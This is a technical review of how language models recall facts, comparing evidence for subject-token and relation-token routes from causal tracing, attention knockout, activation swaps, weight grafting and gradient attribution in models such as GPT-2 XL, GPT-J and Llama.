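# Subject and relation token routes in factual recall by language models

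## How a language model completes a fact, and what the two routes are

In research on language models, factual recall means completing a sentence with a fact that the model learned in training and the prompt leaves out. Given the words "Beats Music is owned by", a model that has learned the fact predicts "Apple" as the next word. This example comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) by Geva, Bastings and colleagues. The model could assemble the answer while it processes the name "Beats Music". It could get part of the answer from the words "owned by", which indicate that the answer is a company or a person. Or it could look up the answer only at the position from which it predicts the next word.

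The difference matters when correcting a fact inside a model. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an edit that changes footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British and also shifts the model's answers about his wife towards Britain. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models of up to about 8 billion parameters, because the experiments need direct access to weights and internal states.

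Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Beats Music, owned by, Apple). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used this format for their experiments in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and most later work does the same. Some facts also need a year. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020, so "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single right completion without one. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) add the year as a fourth element in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*.

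### From the prompt to the next token

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The name "Pietro Mennea" becomes Piet, ro, Men and nea. Answers are split into tokens too, so experiments often score only the first one ("Wash" for "Washington"). If each word of the Beats Music prompt is one token, "Music" is the last subject token, the first position that can draw on the whole name. The word "by" is both the last relation token and the final token, from which the model predicts the answer.

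Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers: 48 in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 28 in GPT-J, which has 6 billion. Every layer contains an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer (a small two-layer neural network), and each of them adds something to the vector:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention adds and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the MLP adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

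Attention uses many heads in parallel. At each position, a head compares a query computed there with keys computed at that position and earlier ones. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one, then adds the weighted sum of the corresponding value vectors to the residual stream. Only attention moves information between positions. The MLP takes the vector at one position and writes its output back to the same position. Many researchers treat the MLP as a key-value memory, in which an input that resembles a stored key triggers a stored output. For example, a vector representing Beats Music may trigger an output that contains "Apple".

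In these models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The state at "Music" is therefore the same whether the prompt continues with "is owned by" or "was launched in", and the network computes it without any information about the question. A different word order can change this. In "The owner of Beats Music is", the last subject token can attend to "owner". In ordinary prose, the words that identify the relation may even come after the object. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, address this by first giving the model the whole passage with the names blanked out, then having it fill them in.

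After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final token to predict the next one. A matrix converts this vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers can also apply this matrix to a vector from an earlier layer or another position and list the tokens that score highest, a method called vocabulary projection or the logit lens. Geva and colleagues applied it to the updates that MLPs write at the subject in GPT-2 XL. For Beats Music, one strong update in layer 20 projected to tokens including "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod", "iOS" and "cloud".

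This evidence is suggestive but easy to overinterpret. The matrix fits the last layer, and Geva and colleagues call the projection an approximation that is worst in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the projection fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A high score for "Apple" at "Music" also doesn't establish that any later layer uses that information. Establishing that requires intervening in the computation and checking whether the answer changes.

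### The subject route

On the subject route, the network builds up the answer at the subject tokens, and attention later moves it to the final token. In the first stage, called enrichment, MLP sublayers add attributes of Beats Music to the vector at "Music". The relation comes later in the sentence, so enrichment cannot be specific to ownership. The layer-20 update is consistent with this, since "Apple" appears in it among other words about technology. Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism of this kind in 2022. Geva and colleagues extended it into a three-step account, in which attributes accumulate at the subject, the relation reaches the final token, and attention then extracts the attribute that matches the relation.

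This report follows Niwa and colleagues in using "route" to mean a path by which information reaches the prediction, not a separate set of components. One attention head can serve two routes at once. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found heads in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that attend to both the subject and the relation and add information from each.

### What the relation contributes

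A relation route is any path on which content of the answer comes from the relation tokens or first appears at the final token. The relation can play three roles, so showing that it matters is not enough to establish such a path.

In selection, the relation only determines which attribute the final token reads from the subject. All the content of "Apple" comes from "Music", so selection belongs to the subject route, which needs it to retrieve the right attribute. A swap experiment in *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) shows the kind of signal selection requires. Agarwal ran a prompt asking for the capital of France and, at a chosen layer, replaced the state at the final token with the state from a prompt asking for the language of Japan. Across all the question types in the control, at the best middle layer of each of four open models, 79 to 86 percent of such swaps produced the donor's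 attribute for the original subject (here, "French"), and at most 11 percent produced the donor's own answer (here, "Japanese"). So a state at the final token can carry "language" without yet carrying any particular language.

The second role is a relation prior. The words "owned by" raise the scores of companies in general, whatever the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found attention heads that raise many cities for prompts ending in "has the capital city", largely regardless of the country. MLPs at the final token do something similar. Other heads in the study respond to the subject and ignore the relation, raising "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country. If one part of the network raises everything connected with Beats Music and another raises all companies, "Apple" receives both boosts and can score highest without any part selecting it specifically.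 Preliminary results in the same paper suggest that the relation prior depends more on the subject in larger models.

In last-token recall, the network looks up the subject-specific answer at the final token. The name and the relation must both reach that token, but the fact is not retrieved at "Music". In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in small models that they had fine-tuned on facts about films. They call last-token recall "recall" and the subject route the "enrichment" pathway.

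Agarwal's swap is consistent with selection but does not rule out the other two explanations. A general boost for languages would also produce "French" if it were added to a representation of France that favours "Paris" and "French" equally. So would a late lookup, after the name "France" arrives. Agarwal also moved states between the subject positions of two prompts, and in early and middle layers the model then gave the new subject's answer in 90 to 100 percent of cases. In the very first layers, though, this swap is close to typing a different name, so it shows that the subject's identity is available there but not that its attributes are.

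The table sets out what each role, acting alone, predicts for the Beats Music prompt.

| Intervention | Selection | Relation prior | Last-token recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the subject, keep the relation | The final token reads the owner from the new subject | The same companies get the same boost | The final token looks up the new subject's owner |
| Change the relation, keep the subject | A different attribute of Beats Music comes out | A different class of words gets the boost | The final token looks up a different fact |
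| Stop the final token from attending to the subject | "Apple" disappears | Companies still score high, with no preference for the right one | "Apple" disappears |
| Remove enrichment at "Music" but let the name through | "Apple" disappears | Companies still score high, with no preference for the right one | "Apple" survives |
| Switch off the MLPs at the final token | "Apple" survives | The boost shrinks | "Apple" disappears |

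Changing the words of the prompt exposes a relation prior but cannot separate selection from last-token recall, since both give the new correct answer. Cutting attention to the subject does not separate them either, because a lookup at the final token also needs the name. The interventions in the last two rows do separate them, but they are the hardest to carry out cleanly. Early MLPs may help assemble a name from its pieces, so switching them off can damage the name along with the attributes. Weight grafting, which runs a fine-tuned model's weights at some positions and the original's at others, avoids part of this problem. A model may also use several roles at once, in which case it may still answer "Apple" after any single intervention. In their summary of recent work, Popovič and Färber describe retrieval as the sum of contributions from several mechanisms.

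### The relation or its position

The word "by" is the last token of both the relation and the prompt. Most test prompts end this way, which undermines many inferences about the relation's role. All the information needed for the prediction must reach the final token, whatever word it is. If an intervention at "by" destroys the answer, the cause may therefore be the token's position and have little to do with its being part of the relation.

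Liu and colleagues scrambled the relation words with noise, then restored the output of single sublayers to see which brought the correct answer back. In GPT-2 XL, restoring an output at the last relation token raised the answer's probability by 2.23 percentage points on average across layers, compared with 0.06 at earlier relation tokens after the subject and 0.03 at relation words before the subject. They conclude that the last relation token is the decisive position for processing the relation, but the token's position in the prompt explains the results at least as well. In one of their prompts, "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is", the last relation token is "is", which carries almost no information about languages. The phrase that names the relation, "mother tongue language", comes before the subject, where restoring outputs had almost no effect. In Llama-2, the effect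 at the last relation token was only 0.06 points.

The papers also define relation tokens differently. Geva and colleagues counted every token outside the subject as relation, though they treated the final position separately when they blocked attention. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) counts only the tokens that express the relation. Niwa and colleagues split "played for", treating "played" as the relation span and "for" as the last position.

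Nief and colleagues checked this more directly by ending the prompt on a word that is neither part of the relation nor a preposition attached to it. They asked who starred in a movie alongside Brad Pitt and began the answer with "An actor named". The results resembled those for their ordinary prompts, and retrieval still took place at the final token, "named". So for facts learned in fine-tuning, the position itself matters.

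The start of the prompt causes a similar problem. In GPT-style models, blocking attention to the first position hurts the prediction whichever token is there, and the Beats Music prompt begins with the subject. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject tokens, the answer's probability fell by up to 60 percent, but it fell by only up to 40 percent when they left the first position unblocked. The subject still mattered, but less than the 60 percent figure suggests.

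### Stored, retrieved, changed

Discussions of these experiments often run together where a fact is stored, where the model retrieves it, and where an editor can change it.

A transformer stores facts in its weights, and it uses the same weights at every position. The MLP in layer 20 that processes "Music" also processes "by". Strictly speaking, then, a fact is not stored "at the subject token". The model retrieves a fact at a token when the weights in some layer add the answer to the residual stream at that position. The same stored association could in principle support the subject route in one prompt and last-token recall in another. Attention heads may store associations too, as well as MLPs. In about 30 percent of the cases where attention produced the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39 percent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked the subject to that answer.

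Meng and colleagues traced recall to middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token, then built ROME, an editing method that rewrites one such MLP so that the subject triggers a new answer. They took ROME's success as support for their account of where facts are stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked the connection fact by fact on 652 facts in GPT-J. They found that edits did not work best at the layers where a fact's trace was strongest, although they should if tracing finds where the fact is stored. The correlation between trace strength and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8 percent.

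Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could match the effect of adjusting the whole model. A successful edit shows that changing a location can produce a new answer, but not whether the original answer came from there. Success at "Music" is therefore weak evidence for the subject route, as is success at "by" for last-token recall.

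## Blocking and restoring internal signals at each position

Much of the evidence about these routes comes from two kinds of intervention, neither of which changes the model's weights. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt part of the prompt, then restore one internal state at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. In attention knockout, they leave the prompt intact and block one position from attending to another.

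### Causal tracing with a corrupted subject

Meng and colleagues trace a fact by running the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the vector at every position after every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject tokens before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of such vectors, and the model usually loses the answer.
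3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one vector, at one position and one layer, with its clean value. The model computes everything downstream as usual.

Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the correct answer in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect is what the corruption costs, and the indirect effect of a state is how much of that loss its restoration makes good:

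$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o] \qquad\qquad \text{IE}(i,\ell) = P_{*,\ \text{clean}\ x_i^{\ell}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

In 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the noise lowered the answer's average probability from 27.0 to 8.5 percent, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring single vectors had large effects in two places. One was the final token in the last layers, which is no surprise, since the model makes its prediction there. The other was the last subject token in the middle layers. Restoring the one vector after layer 15 returned 8.7 points on average, nearly half the loss. (An appendix to the same paper implies a smaller peak, of about 6.5 points.)

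Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. Restoring a single sublayer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention only 1.6. At the final token, attention had the larger effect, about 8 points around layer 32. They also restored a vector from an early layer at the subject while freezing the later MLPs there at their corrupted outputs. Restoring the early vector then no longer helped, though restoring vectors from higher layers still did. Freezing attention in the same way did not cause this loss, so the prediction depends on what the middle MLPs compute at the subject.

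Individual prompts varied in ways the averages don't show. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi". In one low-confidence case, a question about a musician's instrument, no part of the name stood out. The model seemed to guess the piano from the word "performing" in the prompt, which would mean it relied on a relation prior.

The same two sites appear in GPT-J and in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also found them in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in two diffusion models of similar size, LLaDA and Dream. Diffusion models fill in masked words and let every token attend to the whole input, so the last subject token can draw on relation words that come after it. In these models the early site was still the MLPs at the last subject token, but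 its effect was weaker and more spread out. The relative contribution of attention and MLPs is less settled. Park and Jo found a secondary contribution from early attention in Qwen2.5, whereas Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, report that the earliest attention layers contribute more than the MLPs in Qwen-based models.

The sharpness of the peak depends on the method of corruption. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts. Instead of adding noise, they swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The MLP peak at the last subject token was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped names, where it hardly stood out. They suspect that noise pushes the network into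 states it never enters on ordinary text, and they found some signs of this in a different task. Restoring several layers together also gave a more pronounced peak than restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects.

Zhang and Nanda do not dismiss the noise results, and in some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J the swap gave the sharper peak. Still, the replications in newer models also use noise and multi-layer windows, so they confirm the location of the early site better than its size.

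### Blocking attention from the final token

Causal tracing shows where restoring a state is enough to recover the answer. Geva and colleagues cut individual attention links to find out when information travels to the final token, and from where. They set a link's attention score to minus infinity before the softmax in the chosen layers, which makes its weight zero. The remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one.

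They applied this to 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J answered correctly, all from CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built. Each intervention covered a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL or five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject tokens in the middle to upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other tokens, except the final one, lowered it by 35 to 45 percent in earlier layers. These are relative losses, so they are not directly comparable with the percentage points of causal tracing.

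Within the subject, the last token mattered most to the prediction. Geva and colleagues let the prompt's final token attend to only one subject token in GPT-2 XL. The model usually kept its prediction when that was the last subject token, but the prediction's probability typically fell by 50 to 100 percent when it was an earlier one.

The figures for the other tokens are harder to interpret as a measure of the relation. In "Beats Music is owned by", the word "owned" comes after the name and may already have picked up information about it, so blocking "owned" can remove part of the subject as well. The final token, "by", is not blocked. The special status of the first position inflates the subject's effect, and in GPT-J it distorts the relation's effect even more. Blocking the non-subject tokens in layers 5 to 20 lowered the answer's probability by about 20 percent, but by less than 5 percent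 when the final token could still attend to the first position. After this correction, both models still showed distinct peaks for subject and non-subject tokens. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the non-subject tokens in just one layer had no noticeable effect, so they probably contribute over several layers.

### Evidence for the three-step account

The order of these peaks suggested the three steps of enrichment, arrival of the relation and extraction. To test for enrichment, Geva and colleagues measured how much information a vector contains about its subject. For each subject, they gathered words from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it and removed common words, leaving about 1,100 tokens. They then projected the vector onto the vocabulary and defined its attributes rate as the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens that belong to this set.

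At the last subject token, the attributes rate rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent, far above the rates at the other positions measured. For the average of the name's input vectors, before any layer had processed them, the rate was only 4.1 percent in GPT-2 XL and 11.5 percent in GPT-J. The researchers then set the outputs of ten consecutive sublayers at the last subject token to zero. Removing early MLPs cut the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88 percent, compared with less than 30 percent for removing attention.

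This is good evidence that early MLPs make the subject's vector richer in related words, though not that any later layer uses them.

To measure extraction, Geva and colleagues projected each attention sublayer's output at the final token onto the vocabulary. They counted an extraction when the top-scoring token matched the model's eventual answer. The table gives the percentage of prompts with an extraction in at least one layer.

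| What the final token cannot attend to | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| All subject tokens | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Only the last subject token | 37.7 | 41.1 |
| All non-subject tokens, including itself | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| All non-subject tokens except itself | 42.1 | 44.4 |
| Only itself | 39.4 | 46.7 |

In GPT-2 XL, blocking the subject looks about as damaging as blocking everything else. As the last row shows, stopping the final token from attending to itself does most of the damage that blocking all non-subject tokens does, even though every other relation word remains available. The drop from 68.2 to 31.5 percent therefore reflects the final position as much as the relation. In GPT-J, blocking the subject is clearly more damaging than blocking the rest.

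When attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the projection of the subject's vector onto the vocabulary. So attention does not simply copy the subject's most prominent word. Either the vector holds the answer in a form that the projection captures poorly, or the attention head supplies part of the association itself. In the second case, the answer first appears at the final token, which makes the subject route hard to distinguish from last-token recall.

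Geva and colleagues also gave attention the subject's vectors from earlier layers in place of the current ones. This cut extractions by up to half, which supports the claim that extraction depends on enrichment. Doing the same at non-subject positions had a smaller effect, because their vectors were largely usable after the first layer. A gradient analysis in the same paper gave consistent results.

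MLPs also produced answers. In 31.3 percent of the GPT-2 XL prompts and 41 percent of the GPT-J prompts, the update from at least one MLP at the final token ranked the answer first. Often an attention sublayer had already produced the answer, so the MLP may only have strengthened it. Geva and colleagues report that an MLP produced the answer and attention never did in 10.2 percent of cases in GPT-2 XL. These cases, which the three-step account does not cover, are the natural candidates for last-token recall.

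### Does the relation arrive first?

Agarwal also swapped the final token's state in four newer models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to test the order in which subject and relation information arrives there. The donor prompt differed only in its relation or only in its subject. Agarwal defined the onset as the first point at which more than 40 percent of swaps succeeded in two consecutive tested layers.

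| Model | Layers | Onset for relation | Onset for subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

In every model, the relation reached the final token 10 to 16 layers before the subject did. With a stricter threshold of 50 percent, the gap shrank to between 4 and 10 layers, but the order was the same. In early layers, only about 2.4 percent of final-token swaps carried over the donor's subject. In late layers, 88 to 97 percent did, and swapping the state at the subject itself rarely worked because the information from the name had already reached the final token.

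This is stronger evidence than knockout because the swap changes the answer predictably rather than just damaging it. However, it comes from short, uniform prompts, and most of the eight question types concern words and grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. Prompts such as "The capital of France is" also put the relation before the subject, so the model can already use the relation when it processes the name.

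*Paths Not Taken*, which uses a narrower set of relation tokens in its knockout experiments, found that blocking the subject and blocking the relation both caused their large drops in layers 10 to 20, in English and in other languages. This result can be consistent with "relation first", because knockout with a window of several layers blurs the timing. Both kinds of information may also move through the same layers, with the relation governing the final token earlier, so "relation first" does not require two separate periods of transfer.

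### Corrupting the relation instead

Liu and colleagues added noise to the relation words instead of the subject. The effect at the last relation token was largest in GPT-J, where it averaged 3.15 percentage points across layers, and tiny in Llama-2. At the last subject token, the effect averaged 0.04 points or less in all three models. The researchers argue that earlier work had missed the relation's contribution, and they built an editing method around it.

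The near-zero effect at the subject follows from the experiment's design. In "Beats Music is owned by", the vector at "Music" does not depend on the words after it, so it is the same in all three runs and restoring it changes nothing. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) notes that patching positions before the corrupted tokens is pointless in models with this property. Any small effect Liu and colleagues measured at the subject must come from prompts where some relation words precede the name. In other prompts, their experiment could not have detected the subject route, however strong it was.

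Corrupting the subject also hides effects that come from the relation words alone. Those words keep their clean input, so any boost that "owned by" gives to all companies is present in both the clean and corrupted runs, and restoring it changes nothing. Meng and colleagues' result is therefore not evidence against a relation prior.

When the subject is corrupted, large effects appear at the last subject token and the final token. When the relation is corrupted, they appear at the last relation token, which is the final token in these prompts. The final token therefore shows large effects in both experiments, as one would expect if its position explains them.

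The effect sizes are also hard to compare. Liu and colleagues report averages over all layers, whereas the 8.7 points at the subject is a peak in one layer. The very low figure for Llama-2 may mean that restoring single outputs helps little in that model, or that the noise did little harm. Either would produce a small raw difference in probability. Park and Jo avoid this problem by dividing each effect by the loss that the corruption caused, so that 100 percent means full recovery.

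Liu and colleagues also examined which tokens scored highest at the last relation token. For each relation, they collected 200 typical answers from the database Wikidata, such as languages for "is a native speaker of", and measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were on the list. In GPT-2 XL, the share rose until about layer 36 and then levelled off. Blocking MLPs at that position reduced it much more than blocking attention did. For a prompt about the footballer Evan Dimas Darmono's native language, the top tokens at layer 35 included "English", "Arabic", "Sanskrit", "Hindi" and "Italian".

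From this they conclude that the model extracts the answer from attributes that accumulate at the relation. Their examples fit a relation prior well. Sanskrit and Italian have nothing to do with this player, and seem to be there because the question is about languages. The evidence that the model then picks the right answer from among them is weaker. They argue that the answer's rank improves over the layers along with the share of typical answers, with a rank correlation of 0.97 in GPT-2 XL and 0.73 in GPT-J. But any two quantities that rise with depth will correlate in this way, and the correct answer has to rise at the final token under every account. They also point out that 68 percent of the correct answers in GPT-2 XL, and 83 percent in GPT-J, are on the relation's list. This shows only that the answer to a question about languages is usually a common language, and the percentages would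 be the same for a model that took every answer from the subject.

Repeating the count with the subject corrupted would be more informative. If the languages still accumulated, they would come from the relation alone, but if they disappeared, the subject's name would be helping to produce them.

### Questions with several answers

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied prompts that ask for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and kept only cases where all three answers were correct. Their prompts happen to separate the final token from the relation. In "List the name of three songs performed by Ed Sheeran: 1." the relation words come before the subject, and the prompt ends on a list number.

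With noise on the subject, restoring MLP outputs helped in early layers at the subject and in late layers at the final token, and restoring attention helped in the middle layers at the final token, which is a familiar pattern. The strongest restorations raised the answer's probability by around 55 percentage points. Noise on the answers already given had effects of about the same size. The model therefore also draws on those earlier answers, a source separate from the subject and relation that a one-answer prompt cannot reveal.

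Yan and Jia summed what the attention heads carry from the subject tokens to the final token and projected the sum onto the vocabulary. In the middle layers, it mostly promoted the subject's own name. It promoted the answers much less, and this effect was clear only for cities. They then blocked attention from the final token to the subject in all layers and compared the MLP outputs at the final token with and without the block. When the subject was available, the MLPs promoted all three answers, including those the model had already listed. From about layer 28, attention and MLPs together pushed the answers already listed back down.

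On this description, attention delivers the name to the final token, where MLPs turn it into answers. This sounds more like last-token recall than the extraction Geva and colleagues found. The final token is not a relation word, so the late MLP effect cannot come from one. Yet the early MLPs at the subject also mattered, so enrichment probably plays some part. Attention might carry Ed Sheeran's songs in a form the projection does not detect, with the MLPs only amplifying them. Yan and Jia acknowledge that they cannot distinguish recall from the amplification of something the model has already recalled. They used a single prompt template for each model and dataset.

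### What overwriting activations cannot show

Some of these disagreements come from how the method works, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Patching activations from one prompt into another reveals only the parts of a network that respond to the difference between the prompts. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching finds components that distinguish the two people but misses any that raise the scores of countries in general. To find what determines which attribute the model retrieves, the prompts must differ in the relation, for instance by asking for the Colosseum's city in one and its country in the other.

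Restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient to recover the answer, given everything else in the corrupted run, while damaging it tests whether it is necessary. If a component needs both the name and the relation to produce "Apple" and both are corrupted, repairing only one does not recover the answer, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters. Conversely, if the subject route and last-token recall can each produce "Apple" alone, blocking only one does not change the answer.

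Networks may compensate for damage during the run. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which other components made up for about 70 percent of what a disabled one had contributed. Similarly, when Yan and Jia stopped the final token from attending to itself, the MLPs at that position promoted the answers more than before. A small drop after a knockout is therefore weak evidence that the blocked path is unimportant. Information can also reach the final token indirectly. If the final token cannot attend to "Music" in layers 20 to 28, it may still get the name from "owned", which attended to "Music" earlier. Geva and colleagues block windows of layers partly for this reason, but they acknowledge that some information may still leak through.

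The most serious limitation of causal tracing in deciding between the subject route and last-token recall is that restoring a vector restores everything it contains. Tracing therefore gives the same result whether the clean state at "Needle" in layer 15 already holds "Seattle" or holds only a well-assembled name that later layers look up at the final token.

Niwa and colleagues come closer to separating these explanations, because their paired prompts contain the same name and differ only in the year. They took the state at the last subject token from a prompt about one year and inserted it into a prompt about another. In all four models, this raised the answer for the first year, lowered the answer for the second and left answers for other years nearly unchanged. Repairing the name cannot explain this effect, since the name was the same in both prompts. A general signal for the year, which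 they estimated from other subjects, cannot explain it either, since it reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The subject's state thus seems to contain something specific to that person in that year, as the subject route requires. However, the year comes before the name in these prompts, so the model can use it when processing the name, which it could not do if the year came last.

Even a well-chosen activation swap cannot show which weights retrieved the fact, because the inserted vector depends on all the layers before it. Identifying those weights requires weight grafting, the method of Nief and colleagues.

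## Gradient scores for tokens and neurons

Causal tracing and attention knockout need a separate run of the model for every state or link that researchers test. Gradients take much less computation because one forward and one backward pass give the slope of the answer's score with respect to every internal value, which is how fast the score would change if that value changed slightly. Slopes describe only small changes, which limits their use for studying routes. There, researchers ask about large changes, such as how the score for "Apple" changes when the model loses access to "Beats Music".

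### Sensitivity and salience

The size of the gradient at a token measures sensitivity, or how strongly a small change to the token's vector would affect the score. Multiplying the gradient by the vector gives salience, an estimate of how much the token's current vector contributes to the score. A token with a large gradient can still contribute little if its vector is small.

Geva and colleagues computed salience at every layer of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Write $f_c^{\ell}$ for the function that takes all the vectors after layer $\ell$ and returns the logit of the predicted token $c$. The score $s_i^{\ell}$ of position $i$ is then

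$$g_i^{\ell} = \nabla_{x_i^{\ell}} f_c^{\ell}(x_1^{\ell},\dots,x_N^{\ell}) \odot x_i^{\ell} \qquad\qquad s_i^{\ell} = \frac{\lVert g_i^{\ell}\rVert_2}{\sum_j \lVert g_j^{\ell}\rVert_2}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the length of a vector. The scores in each layer sum to one. Here is an example with two tokens, two-entry vectors and invented numbers.

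| | "Music" | "by" |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | (4, 3) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Gradient of the "Apple" logit | (1, −1) | (3, 4) |
| Size of the gradient (sensitivity) | 1.4 | 5 |
| Gradient times vector | (4, −3) | (0.75, 1) |
| Length of that product | 5 | 1.25 |
| Share of the total (salience) | 80% | 20% |
| Sum of the product's entries | 1 | 1.75 |

The model is more sensitive to "by", but "Music" has the higher salience. The last row shows a weakness of using lengths, which is that they ignore signs. At "Music", one entry raises the answer's logit by about 4 and the other lowers it by about 3, so the net contribution is only 1, less than that of "by". Even a token that lowers the answer's logit can have a large share.

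### Subject and relation tokens across the layers

For "Beats Music is owned by", Geva and colleagues found that the subject tokens stayed relevant deep into both models, while "owned" mattered only in the first few layers. The final token's share grew with depth until it held nearly all the relevance. Averages over their CounterFact prompts showed the same pattern, with the subject relevant through about the first two thirds of the layers, or until roughly layer 32 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. The researchers took this as support for their three-step account, and the order matches what Agarwal found by swapping states.

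Some of this pattern would appear under any mechanism. The model computes the logit from the final token's last vector alone, so the gradient at every other position is zero at that point. The shares also sum to one, so "owned" can lose share just because the final token gains relevance.

The score for "owned" declines early, which suggests that its information has moved to other tokens, but it doesn't show how the final token uses that information. Under both selection and a relation prior, "owned" affects the "Apple" logit in the first layers and the final token then carries that effect, so the gradient scores cannot distinguish the two roles. The subject stays relevant for many layers, but this doesn't distinguish the subject route from last-token recall, because a bare name at "Music" would matter as much as an enriched one. Causal tracing has the same limitation.

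Scoring the difference between two answers would remove part of the ambiguity. *Locating Factual Knowledge in GPT-2*, a worked example for the Inseq toolkit, does this for prompts such as "The capital of Spain is", comparing "Madrid" with "Paris". A boost that raises both capitals equally cancels out, so relation words keep a high score only if they help separate the right answer from the wrong one. The example plots show that middle layers play a role at the last subject token, in line with causal tracing. These plots cover individual prompts and do not establish how relation words score on average.

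Popovič and Färber used the gradient score as a baseline in a more recent model, Llama with 1 billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier to recognise the relation from the outputs of attention heads, then traced its decisions back to individual tokens. On manual inspection, their own score picked out relation words such as "crosses" more often than the gradient score did. However, their score explains the classifier's decision rather than the model's answer, and a relation word can carry information that helps the classifier without much affecting the model's prediction.

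### Integrated gradients and knowledge neurons

A plain gradient can miss a contribution that has levelled off, a problem called saturation. Suppose a neuron's effect on the answer equals its activation up to 1, then stays at 1, and the neuron's actual activation is 2. The slope at 2 is zero, so gradient times activation is also zero, even though switching the neuron off would remove the whole effect. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the slope along a path from a baseline to the actual value. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the activation of 2 gives the full effect of 1.

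Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied this method to the intermediate values inside the MLPs of BERT, a model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. Let $P_x(v)$ be the probability of the correct answer to prompt $x$ when a neuron has the value $v$, and let $\bar w$ be its normal value. The neuron's score is

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar w}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P_x\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar w\right)}{\partial w}, \qquad m = 20$$

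For a single neuron, the exact integral equals $P_x(\bar w) - P_x(0)$, the probability lost by switching that neuron off. The score therefore depends on using zero as the baseline. A neuron that is equally active on all text can score highly, but would score close to zero if the baseline were its average activation.

For each fact, Dai and colleagues scored neurons on about nine paraphrased prompts and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of the prompts. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting their activations to zero lowered the correct answer's probability by 29 percent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 percent.

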